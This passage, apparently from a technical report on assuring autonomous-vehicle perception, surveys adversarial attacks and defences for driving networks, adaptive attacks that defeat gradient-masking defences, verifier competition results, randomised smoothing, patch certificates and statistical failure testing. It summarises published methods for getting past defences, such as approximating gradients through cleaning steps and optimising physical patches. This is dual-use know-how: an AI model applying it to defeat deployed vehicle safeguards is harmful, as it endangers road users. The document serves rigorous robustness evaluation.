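| Defence | Random noise | One-step gradient attack | Auto-PGD | Robust Physical Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 61.0 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Median blurring | 89.9 | 75.0 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 96.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 89.0 |
| Diffusion model | 98.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 90.0 |

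Mixed adversarial training raised recall in every column. But mean average precision, which also penalises false detections, was lower than with no defence against Auto-PGD (87.9 compared with 95.1) and Robust Physical Perturbations (82.0 compared with 89.0). The choice of training attack mattered even more. A detector trained only on Robust Physical Perturbations scored 40.8 against the one-step attack, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector.

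Contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent altered versions of an image similarly, is the only defence with tabulated results on clean stop signs. Its recall on those signs was 97 to 98 per cent, but its gains under attack were modest.

Adversarial training adds no delay once the car is driving, but cleaning each frame takes time. The simple cleaning methods took about 20 milliseconds a frame, or 40 per cent of the time between frames at 20 frames a second. DiffPIR, a diffusion method, took one to two seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 m in that time, and the simulated car in the stop-sign tests needed only about 15 m to stop. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this delay unacceptable. The diffusion results therefore show what cleaning might achieve with much faster software.

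### Five attacks and four defences in 2020

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about steering networks in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They attacked three networks trained on real road images and counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering command by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, four of the five attacks succeeded about 98 per cent of the time on average. The fifth, an iterated gradient attack with only five steps, succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

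Adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs, helped only against the iterated gradient attack and one other optimisation attack. On one network, adversarial training cut the iterated attack's success rate from 59.2 to 39.3 per cent. Monitoring the graphics processor's memory and workload caught attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame, but could hardly detect a fixed perturbation prepared in advance. Feature squeezing detected all five attacks to some extent. At its best setting, it caught 78 per cent of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean ones.

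Deng and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get past feature squeezing because it was too slow to run during a drive. That reason applies to perturbations computed frame by frame, but an attacker who prints a patch can spend a week computing it beforehand.

They also advised manufacturers to keep their networks confidential, because perturbations computed on one network succeeded on another only about 4 per cent of the time. Secrecy may well reduce attacks, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a test should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. A defence may keep some information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each frame meet that standard.

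### When the attacker knows about the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The 2025 OpenPilot and YOLO study describes no such attacks. It tested its retrained networks on ready-made attacked images, and it reports no perturbation optimised through a cleaning step. Its results therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the defences, which is the easiest case to defend against.

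Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven of them denied the attacker a useful gradient but did not remove the harmful perturbations. Adaptive attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the seventh partly.

The methods were fairly simple. If a defence rounds the colours, a step with no useful gradient, the attacker passes the image through the rounding, computes the network's gradient at the rounded image, and applies it to the original as if the rounding had changed nothing. This works because a cleaning step has to leave images nearly unchanged to avoid spoiling clean ones. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, the same technique that makes printed patches work at many distances.

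| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, cleaning with a generative network | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Combining it with adversarial training made the network weaker than adversarial training alone, which kept 47 per cent accuracy at the same perturbation budget in a version by Madry and colleagues. The engineers had trained the combined network against an attack that could not find the worst perturbations.

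Bit-depth reduction and random resizing were among the defences that failed in 2018, and both are among the cleaning methods in the 2025 driving study. The earlier failures involved classifiers and digital images, so they don't prove that a printed patch could defeat the same steps in a car, but a tester can try the same methods of attack.

Researchers soon began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen published defences it examined, nearly all of which had already faced an adaptive attack. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the originals and needed no new tools. To fool detectors of adversarial examples,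 for instance, they often altered an image until its representation inside the network matched that of a genuine image from another class. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

More recent tests on object detectors gave similar results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences with 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences. Complex or randomised defences, and those based on properties common to all patches, were relatively robust. The detector's average precision on the attacked object was a much better guide to a defence's performance than how accurately the defence located the patch, which was a poor one.

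*FlyTrap* (2025) was built to bypass consistency checks such as VisionGuard, which checks an object detector's output against the vehicle's own motion. It uses a patterned umbrella to draw a camera-guided drone towards the person it is following. The pattern makes the target appear to shrink gradually, as if it were moving away at a plausible speed, and the optimisation can also keep several networks in agreement. The attack was on a drone, so a car's checks still need to be tested separately, but it shows that an attacker can also optimise for physical plausibility.

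### False alarms

A detector that runs on every frame has a great many chances to be wrong. At 20 frames a second it checks 72,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly raises an alarm on one clean frame in 10,000, that makes

72,000 / 10,000 = 7.2 false alarms an hour

At the 5 per cent rate of feature squeezing in the 2020 comparison, there would be one false alarm a second. Attacks are also rare. If a car meets one attack in 10,000 hours of driving, a detector that raises 7.2 false alarms an hour will raise 72,000 for each real attack, even if it detects every attack.

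Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the number of false reactions. Three consecutive false alarms would almost never happen if they were independent, but a low sun or a wet lens lasts for many frames. Suppose each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 7.2 false alarms an hour then come in about 3.6 bursts, a quarter of which last at least three frames, so the car still reacts about once an hour. Waiting for the third frame also delays the response to a real attack.

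Testing for a low false-alarm rate takes many hours of clean driving. To claim less than one false alarm in 100 hours at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 300 hours without a false alarm, spread over the weather and roads in the operating distribution.

### What the car does at an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car or driver responds to it, and a poor response can itself cause a crash. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated several responses in closed loop with OpenPilot. They injected errors directly into the network's output, matching the size of those caused by earlier patch attacks, and did 120 runs for each type of attack. Without any intervention, every attacked run ended in an accident.

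When the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, automatic emergency braking that relied on the same false distance prevented 19 per cent of the accidents. Braking that used an independent sensor prevented all of them, but the simulation assumed that the attacker could not interfere with that sensor. The result shows the value of a trustworthy cross-check, but a real second sensor might also be fooled, as camera and lidar were by the shaped objects.

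They also tried handing control to a second network when its commands and OpenPilot's disagreed for too long. At each step the software updates a running total:

S ← max(0, S + disagreement − b)

The allowance b covers normal differences, and the second network takes over when S passes a threshold. In the distance attacks, this cut collisions with the car ahead from 82.5 to 1.7 per cent of runs. But the share of runs that ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5 to 65.8 per cent, even though the second network received correct sensor data. An adaptive attacker could also try to keep the disagreement below b, in which case S would never grow, however long the attack lasted.

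Responses can also interfere with each other. When the attack falsified both distance and steering, a simulated driver acting alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. Adding emergency braking and limits on the car's commands reduced this to between 50 and 52 per cent. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the braking overriding the driver, but their own results make that doubtful, because the driver with the command limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38 per cent.

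An attacker may want to trigger the detector's alarm. If the car stops whenever the detector finds something suspicious, a strange pattern by the road is enough to stop it in traffic, and such a pattern is probably easier to make than one that looks like a particular sign. If the car instead responds by switching from camera to lidar, the attacker can trigger the camera alarm and then attack the lidar. The tester should therefore set off alarms on purpose, at motorway speed and with a vehicle close behind, and score the car's whole response as a system-level test.

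### Signs of an unsound defence test

The clearest sign of a weak evaluation is that every attack in it predates the defence and none has been redesigned to defeat it. Training and testing on the same attack is almost as bad, because the network may have learned to resist only that attack. A long list of attacks does not help if they are nearly identical. The tester should also combine the results image by image, counting a failure wherever any attack succeeds. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each has a 50 per cent success rate, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

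If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or random noise finds failures that a gradient search misses, that also suggests the defence blocks gradients without making the network more robust. For example, the original white-box attack on thermometer encoding left accuracy at 80 per cent, while a black-box attack using images computed on a different network cut it to 67 per cent.

The YOLO results above call for similar caution. Auto-PGD left recall at 89.3 per cent, but a single gradient step cut it to 61.0 and random noise to 63.1. The detector had no defence at that point, so the likelier explanations are that Auto-PGD was badly fitted or that the attacks had unequal budgets, which the study does not state. Either way, the 99.3 per cent recall after diffusion cleaning was measured against an attack that had hardly worked.

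*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a check for whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. The tester plants adversarial examples in the defended system and runs the attack to see if it finds them. If it misses them, its failure to find others is little evidence that the defence works. This check would have flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

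A report is incomplete if it omits performance on unattacked inputs, because a detector that rejects every frame would stop every attack but be useless. For a defence that raises alarms, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. For a car, testers should repeat this plot for the adaptive attack and show false alarms per hour.

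## Proving that no perturbation within a bound can succeed

An attack can't try every perturbation within the bound, even if it is well adapted to the defence. If each of the 153,600 colour values in a small camera frame may rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the frame has 3^153,600 possible versions. A certificate covers all of them because it is proved for the whole set of images at once.

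A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. The tester gives it a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier returns a proof that the condition holds for every permitted input, a counterexample, or no answer. No answer means only that the method was too imprecise or ran out of time.

### Bounds on a tiny network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output

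y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the output is safe as long as y stays below 0.3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, step by step. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.2, and their sum y lies between 0 and 0.4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove safety. The true maximum is 0.2, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The method overestimates it by treating the two differences as independent, when one is the negative of the other and they can't both be positive.

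A tighter method replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the line 0.5z + 0.1 never falls below ReLU(z). Using it for both terms gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact. This rarely happens in larger networks. At z = 0, the line allows an output of 0.1 where the ReLU gives 0, and this slack can build up from layer to layer.

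Branch and bound removes slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU gives zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. The other case is symmetric, so even plain intervals give the exact answer after one split. But 20 ReLUs that could each be on or off give up to about a million cases. A verifier therefore bounds each case first, drops those it can prove safe and splits only the rest. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier ends with a proof or a counterexample.

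*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method that describes a ReLU exactly by adding an on-or-off variable. To save time, the method refines only the most important units and looks back only a few layers.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU.

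One long-standing benchmark uses small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The tool α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, a much larger network that classifies images and has 138 million parameters.

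The table gives the winner's results on the tasks closest to driving.

| Task | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object detector based on YOLOv2 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO, a traffic-sign detector | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

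A network's size does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The traffic-sign classifiers have only 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to −1 or 1, yet no tool proved any of the properties. The two more accurate classifiers recognise over 95 per cent of German test signs. The problems cover only nine images, with per-pixel limits from 1 to 15, so 36 out of 45 is not a failure rate for traffic-sign classifiers in general.

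The YOLO result is encouraging, but the network is much easier to verify than one a car would use. The task replaces most of YOLOv2 with a far smaller, adversarially trained network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. CCTSDB-YOLO is easier in another way, since only two input numbers vary in each problem.

The YOLO task also shows how much branch and bound may contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved 8 of the 72 properties. It ran without a graphics processor, so slower computation may explain some of the gap.

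Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Of the 50 cruise-control properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other tools found counterexamples to 17, so at least one property has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. The likely explanation is a rule that allows for rounding by accepting a counterexample if its output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds its numbers.

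False proofs are harder to catch. On one set of image classifiers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample, and the designers of that task had already removed the images on which a standard attack found one. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the organisers scored ten of its answers on other tasks as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a tester should run a second verifier on any important result.

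### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for these tools, but its certificates hold only at a stated confidence. It turns the original classifier into a new, smoothed one, which returns the label that the original gives most often when the image contains random noise. For one image, the tester

1. chooses σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise to add to each colour value;
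2. runs the network on a few noisy copies to find the most common label;
3. runs it on a large number of fresh noisy copies and counts how often that label appears;
4. uses the count to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the label's probability under noise;
5. calculates the certified radius, provided p is above one half:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the smoothed classifier's label.

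The proof works because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a distance ‖δ‖. The old and new clouds overlap, so the label can lose only part of its probability. The loss is greatest when the network's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. Then the probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

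In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues use a version of the method that also accounts for the runner-up label. They credit the method to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, and the tester accepts an error rate of 0.001. The zero-failure formula used earlier for clean test runs gives

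p = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993

R = 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6

If 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would grow only to about 1.9. Adding noise would increase the radius faster, but the network would have to recognise the image through that noise.

A car would struggle to run this live, because 10,000 copies of each frame at 20 frames a second means 200,000 network evaluations a second. The error rate applies to each image separately, so an hour of driving (72,000 frames) could produce up to 72 false certificates on average. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a car that runs the original network to save time has no certificate.

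For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, the tester can certify the median output under noise instead. A perturbation of length ε can't move the median outside the range between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the outputs for the original image. If ε equals σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those percentiles are 28 m and 33 m, no perturbation of that length can move the median distance outside that range. Yang and colleagues take this bound from work on object detection by Chiang and colleagues.

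### Why a patch needs its own certificate

A radius of 1.6 offers no protection against a patch. Changing a region of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours alters 1,200 values, and the perturbation has length

0.5 × √1,200 ≈ 17.3

That is more than ten times the certified radius, which would cover a change of this strength in only three pixels. To certify a length of 17.3 with the same number of copies, σ would have to be about 5.4, or more than five times the colour range.

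Patch certificates rely on the fact that a patch can alter only part of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) separates certified recovery, which guarantees the right label despite a patch, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. A system that relies on detection may have to use its fallback often.

One way to achieve recovery is to classify parts of the image separately and take a vote. Suppose an image is 160 pixels wide and the network classifies 160 overlapping vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide, with the last ones wrapping around the edge. A patch 20 pixels wide touches at most 38 strips. In the worst case it moves all 38 votes from the right label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 76. If the right label leads by more than 76 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern.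 The drawback is that the network has to recognise a sign from narrow strips.

Certified detection can work by sliding a mask across the image so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size may be, at least one mask position covers it completely. The system classifies every masked copy. Suppose all the masked copies of a clean image get the label "stop". If an attacker adds a patch, the copy whose mask covers the patch is identical to the corresponding clean copy, so its label is still "stop". If the unmasked patched image gets a different label, the system detects the mismatch and raises an alarm.

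Earlier methods could not certify images that the network misclassified or whose masked copies got different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which can also certify many of these images.

On the road, both approaches have difficulty with distant objects. A 20-pixel mask completely covers a sign that is 20 pixels wide, and the remaining background can't show whether it was a stop sign. The certificate is easiest to obtain when the sign is large in the image, which may be after the car should have begun to brake.

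Most of this work covers classifiers that assign one label to an image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates to classifiers that list every type of object in an image. On photographs from COCO, it reached a certified average precision of 44.9 per cent. When set to guarantee finding half of the labels, it had a guaranteed precision of 56.0 per cent. But these lists don't include locations, so a car couldn't use them to determine whether a person is on the pavement or in its lane. The detectors in the 2026 competition do locate objects, but the proofs for YOLO there cover bounded changes to the image, not a patch of arbitrary colours.

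### Camera motion

A slight turn of the camera can change almost every pixel, so a bound on pixel changes describes it poorly. A geometric certificate instead uses a bound on the camera movement itself, such as rotations of up to one degree.

The competition's MetaRoom task does this for indoor images. Its designers used a dense 3D scan of each scene to work out what a camera would see as it moved, and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. A verifier then checked every image within those limits. This is safe but wasteful, because most of those images don't correspond to any real camera position.

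The best tools proved 93 of 100 MetaRoom properties, but the camera movements were tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. At 20 frames a second, a car going 30 mph moves 67 cm between frames, which is 67,000 times as far as the 0.01 mm movement.

The generated-image task in the table above avoids the waste. One network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier varies only five numbers within set ranges, the distance and four that control the surroundings, and checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The proof covers every picture the first network can draw within those ranges, but not real roads that the network can't draw.

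### From a perception error to the vehicle's path

A certificate for perception becomes more useful if it also limits where the car can go. Suppose a car is d metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the offset it perceives, the perception error is at most η, and wind and road slope push the car sideways by at most w. Then

|next d| ≤ 0.9|d| + 0.1η + w

With η = 0.2 m and w = 0.01 m, a car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre stays within 0.3 m of it. This holds even if an attacker chooses the worst permitted error at every step, so the tester does not have to assume that errors in successive frames are independent. In the road-patch attack described earlier, a car left its highway lane after moving 0.735 m sideways. The bound stays below 0.735 m as long as η is less than 0.635 m.

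Wang, Huang and colleagues do the same calculation with several variables at once. They first bound the perception network's output, then compute every state the system could reach in the next few steps. They demonstrated the two parts separately, and neither example was a vehicle. For the control part, they used an electric motor with four controllers, all stable in the long run. With an estimation error of up to 0.05 in speed and current, they could prove that three of the controllers would keep the motor within its safe limits for 15 steps, but could not prove it for the fourth. For one of the three, the proof failed when the error reached 0.1.

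The perception half used a small network that distinguishes odd from even handwritten digits, with outputs near 1 and 0. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the version with the tightest bounds had an output error bound of about 0.1 on average and 0.29 in the worst case. The two examples use different scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but they show that a controller may need tighter bounds than a verifier can provide. Wang, Huang and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the error.

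Yang and colleagues combine a certified image classifier with a controller for a car's steering. The classifier identifies the weather or road surface from a camera frame. Each class corresponds to a range of cornering stiffness (how strongly the tyres resist sliding sideways), which the controller uses to set a safe speed and to steer. They certify that the predicted class stays within a safe set, even if it changes. On a rainy road, the safe set includes "snow", because that mistake makes the car more cautious, but excludes "sunny".

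On images from the CARLA simulator, an attack cut the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to zero and raised a measure of instability from 0 to 200. With smoothing, the instability was 6.36 at the best noise level. The study reports an attack size of 255 and certified radii of roughly 0.6 to 2.3. If both use the same scale, the attack was far larger than the certified radii, so the remaining instability doesn't contradict the proof.

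Their theorem guarantees a finite limit on the car's deviation from its ideal path, but they don't give that limit in metres, and a tester would still have to compare it with the space in the lane. The safe sets also allow an attacker to make a sunny road look snowy, because that mistake counts as "safe" even if the car slows sharply in front of a lorry.

Both approaches depend on assumptions that may not hold in traffic. One is that the tester knows the equations of motion. Yang and colleagues treat sideways tyre force as proportional to the slip angle, which is accurate only for small angles and fails in a skid. Their equations also leave out other road users, who may brake or swerve in response to the car.

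The error bound also has to include the mistakes that perception makes on unperturbed images. Wang, Huang and colleagues assume there are none. Yang and colleagues' proof for predicted stiffness values needs a known limit on the error for such images. A missed pedestrian fits neither assumption, because the object is missing rather than misplaced by a few centimetres.

Finally, the bound must hold in every state the car might reach. The path calculation allows the car to be 0.3 m left of the lane centre, but a certificate for a frame taken at the centre doesn't cover the view from there. Wang, Huang and colleagues note that proving a bound over the whole input space is much harder than proving it around one image, and that the methods available in 2021 worked only on small, simple networks.

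### Checking what a certificate covers

A tester can first check whether the attack in the safety claim fits within the certified bound by measuring the perturbation as the network receives it, after any cropping and resizing. If the perturbation exceeds the bound, the certificate doesn't apply to that attack.

Most certificates apply to one frame, so the tester has to work out what they imply for a car's whole approach to a sign. If exact proofs cover all 45 frames between 45 m and 15 m from a stop sign, no perturbation within the budget can hide the sign in any of them. If the frames instead have smoothing certificates, each with an error rate of 0.001, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4.5 per cent. Certificates for 66 per cent of a network's test images don't provide this kind of assurance. As with missed detections, the tester should report the longest run of uncertified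 frames as well as the percentage of frames certified.

A proof can also concern a property that has little to do with the harm. The competition's YOLO proofs guarantee that at least one box still identifies the original object. No perturbation within the bound can therefore hide the object, but the proofs don't limit the number of false boxes, so the car might still brake for something that isn't there.

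Training a classifier to be easy to certify usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images too. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95 per cent of images right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for recent classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a per-pixel limit of 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of clean images correctly and had certificates for 66.0 per cent. The same design trained for a limit of 8/255 classified 57.2 per cent correctly and had certificates for 35.5 per cent.

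## Estimating the probability of failure by random sampling

The verifiers described so far prove properties of single networks on limited sets of inputs, not of a whole car in traffic. Random sampling works on a system of any size, because the tester only has to run it and record whether it fails. The tester can then estimate the probability of failure, but the estimate holds only for the operating distribution from which the runs were sampled.

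### From a claim to a number of runs

Before the first run, the tester fixes the operating distribution, the time horizon and a safety condition that a program can check. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a safety margin, a number that stays positive while the system is safe, and counts a run as a failure if the margin reaches zero at any moment. For lane keeping, the margin could be the distance from the car's nearest wheel to the lane marking.

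The horizon matters because a longer run has more chances to fail. If a car fails in 1 per cent of one-minute runs, and the minutes are independent, it fails in 45 per cent of one-hour runs.

The tester then draws n scenarios at random, simulates each with fresh traffic and sensor noise, and counts the k runs that fail. The estimate is k/n. To choose n in advance, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, use a rule based on Chernoff bounds. The chance that k/n misses the true probability by more than θ is at most 2e^(−2nθ²). Setting this equal to an accepted error chance γ and solving for n gives

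n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. This number is the same for a simple car park and a whole city, provided the runs are independent draws.

| Largest error θ | Runs needed at γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.8 trillion |

The rule is too loose to be useful for failure probabilities near one in a million. If all 738 runs pass, it shows only that the failure probability is at most 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times one in a million. Reducing the error margin θ to one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs. If each run took a minute, 10,000 simulators running in parallel would need about 350 years.

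The rule requires so many runs partly because it allows for the widest possible spread of results, which occurs when half the runs fail. With the zero-failure formula, three million runs without a failure are enough to support a bound of one in a million. However, a car whose failure probability is exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of completing those runs without a failure, so a car must be much safer than the bound to pass reliably. Measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent would take about 380 failures, and therefore about 380 million runs. Importance sampling and splitting, which steer the simulation towards failures and correct for this afterwards, can reduce that number.

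### Intervals from the failures observed

The sample-size rule gives the same margin whether no runs fail or half of them do. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes the number of failures into account. If k runs fail, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower limit is the probability at which k or more would occur that often.

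If 5 of 738 runs fail, the estimated probability of failure is 0.68 per cent. The exact interval is 0.22 to 1.6 per cent, while the margin from the rule gives an upper limit of 5.7 per cent. A tester can use the rule to plan the number of runs and report the exact interval afterwards.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* describes the same uncertainty with a Beta distribution. After k failures in N independent runs, it gives the probability of a safe run the distribution

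Beta(N − k, k + 1)

The 5th percentile of this distribution is the exact one-sided lower limit on the safety probability. When k is zero, it equals 0.05^(1/N), so the zero-failure formula is a special case. A fixed controller has a single safety probability, and the Beta distribution describes the tester's uncertainty about it, not variation in the car.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Like the zero-failure bound, these intervals hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs beforehand. Suppose a car fails in 1 per cent of runs, and the tester wants 300 consecutive runs without a failure to claim that it fails less often. A single planned series of 300 runs has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing no failures, which is within the 5 per cent error that 95 per cent confidence allows. If the tester instead restarts the count after every failure, a clean series is certain to come eventually,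 after about 1,900 runs on average. A report of "300 runs without a failure" would look the same in both cases.

A tester who plans to check the results early can require higher confidence at each check. With five planned checks, requiring 99 per cent confidence at each keeps the overall chance of a false claim to at most 5 per cent. The tester then needs 459 runs without a failure, instead of 299, to claim a failure probability below 1 per cent.

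Sequential tests go further and allow a decision after every run. The best-known one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two failure probabilities, such as an acceptable 0.1 per cent and an unacceptable 1 per cent. It keeps a running score that changes by

ln(0.01/0.001) = +2.303 after a failure

ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905 after a safe run

To keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a car at about 5 per cent each, the tester rejects the car when the score reaches +2.944 and accepts it at −2.944. A car with no failures passes after 326 runs, and a single failure adds about 254 more. A car that fails twice within the first 185 runs is rejected. Passing is evidence against a failure probability of 1 per cent, but it doesn't show that the probability is as low as 0.1 per cent.

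Michelmore and colleagues note that sequential schemes might need fewer samples, but they chose a fixed number so that they could calculate it before the experiments and run all the simulations in parallel.

### Bayesian steering networks in a simulator

Their study applied this procedure to end-to-end steering in CARLA. The controller was a modified version of PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, and received greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels from one front camera. It chose steering commands between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1. All the training data came from clear weather at noon.

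The networks were Bayesian. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, but a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the weights, which training narrows. If many sets of weights drawn from this distribution give different commands for the same image, the network is uncertain. Nobody can calculate the exact distribution for a network of this kind, so Michelmore and colleagues compared three approximations:

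- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a long chain of weight samples that approaches the true distribution, without assuming its shape.
- Variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights, which makes sampling fast.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons while the car is driving, so each pass through the network uses a slightly different set of weights.

All three treated only the last few layers as uncertain. The layers that extract features from the image had fixed weights, so the measured uncertainty doesn't include uncertainty about those layers.

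Michelmore and colleagues defined two probabilities. *Probabilistic safety* is the chance that the car stays within a safe set of states at every step up to a time horizon T:

η₁ = P(state at step k is safe, for every k from 0 to T)

*Real-time decision confidence* concerns a single image. It is the chance that a randomly drawn set of weights w gives a command within ε of the one the controller has chosen:

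η₂ = P(|command from w − chosen command| ≤ ε)

Their example is a car with an obstacle in the middle of its lane. If half the sampled weights steer left and half steer right, the average command steers the car straight at the obstacle. If the controller steers left instead, the decision confidence is only about 0.5, which shows that the network's predictions are split between the two sides.

In the experiment to estimate probabilistic safety, the car started about 10 m before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. The weather was varied, and each overall estimate had a margin of 0.05.

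| Approximation | Estimated safety across weathers | Main problem observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 | Widely varying steering took more paths over the boundary |
| Variational inference | 0.91 | The car veered into the centre lane |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 | The car failed catastrophically in rain |

Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but including rain lowered its estimate from 0.87 to 0.58. If the overall figure is an average over runs, at least a third of the runs must have been rainy, because a smaller share could not have lowered the average that far even if every rainy run failed. In a town where it rains for a tenth of the driving time, the same controller would score at least 0.78. The estimate therefore depends on the mix of weather as well as the controller, and testers should report results for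 each type of weather separately so that others can weight them to match their own conditions.

The second experiment used the network's uncertainty to decide when to slow or stop the car. A stationary vehicle was 40 m ahead, in conditions unfamiliar to the network. If decision confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted an operator. Below 0.6, it braked and asked the operator to take over. It also slowed down if confidence was adequate but mutual information exceeded 0.45. Mutual information is high when the sampled networks are each confident but disagree with one another.

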